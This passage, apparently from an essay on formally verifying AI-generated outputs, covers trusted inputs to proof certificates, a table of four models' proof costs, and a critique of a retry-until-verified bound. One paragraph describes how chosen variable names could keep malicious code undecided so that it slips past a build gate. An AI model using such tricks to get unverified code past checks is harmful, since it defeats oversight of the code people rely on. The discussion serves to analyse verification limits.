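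For written answers, a model first splits the answer into separate claims and judges whether the source documents support or contradict each one. Lean then proves that the contradicted claims make up no more than a permitted share of the answer. This proves a calculation about the model's judgments, which may themselves be wrong. Koomullil lists five inputs that the certificates always take on trust:

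- whether two texts mean the same;
- whether a document supports or contradicts a claim;
- how an answer divides into claims;
- how reliable each reasoning step is;
- whether the samples used for statistics are independent and come from the same distribution.

Some claims about code could be checked by proof instead of by the model's own judgment. If a model's explanation of `get_byte` includes "never reads outside the buffer", a safety proof can check that claim, but no such proof exists for "this function is easy to understand".

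### Undecided cases and unchecked tasks

Supporters of output checking point out that its guarantee applies to the output people use. The guarantee remains valid when a vendor updates the model, and it doesn't require access to the weights. Kim and colleagues tested this independence from the model by having four models write proofs for the same 21 translations, seven of which were hard.

| Model writing the proofs | Translations proved | Average time, hard programs | Average cost, hard programs |
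|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20 of 21 | 201 minutes | $40.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21 of 21 | 193 minutes | $27.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 of 21 | 150 minutes | $155.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 of 21 | 137 minutes | $60.78 |

The choice of model changed the cost by a factor of more than five and left one translation without a proof, but it did not affect what a finished proof guarantees.

Critics reply that undecided cases accumulate. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) offers a reassuring formula for loops in which a model retries until a verifier accepts. It divides the work into four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and running the solver. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, the stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the whole process takes an average of 4/δ attempts, or eight when δ = 0.5.

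The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that δ is above zero excludes the difficult cases. In this model, a failed stage is retried, and the process never returns to an earlier stage. If the generated program compiles but is wrong, a sound solver will reject it every time, so δ is zero at the last stage. Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials, but these simulate the same four-stage process, so their agreement with the formula isn't evidence about real language models.

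Retrying also doesn't help when a tool lacks a feature, which caused all seven R2C2 failures. R2C2 took longer on longer programs, and the six eBPF programs without a complete proof had exceeded limits on time, memory or solving. The undecided cases are therefore not a random sample, and high success rates on short programs are weak evidence about large ones. Even if a checker proved 94% of the functions in a project of 500, 30 would remain unproved. Proving the whole project requires proving all 500, because one wrong function can corrupt the results of the others.

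If certain variable names keep a detector from finding either a proof or a failing input, an attacker can also use them to keep malicious code undecided. The build system will stop that code only if it blocks everything without a "safe" verdict, and a team with hundreds of undecided functions may be tempted to let them through.

The critics also object that checking outputs doesn't show how reliable the model is on unchecked tasks. A system that retries until it has a proof can have a perfect record of released translations even if most first attempts are wrong. That record is a good reason to trust the next proved translation, but not to trust the same model's explanation of what the translated code does.
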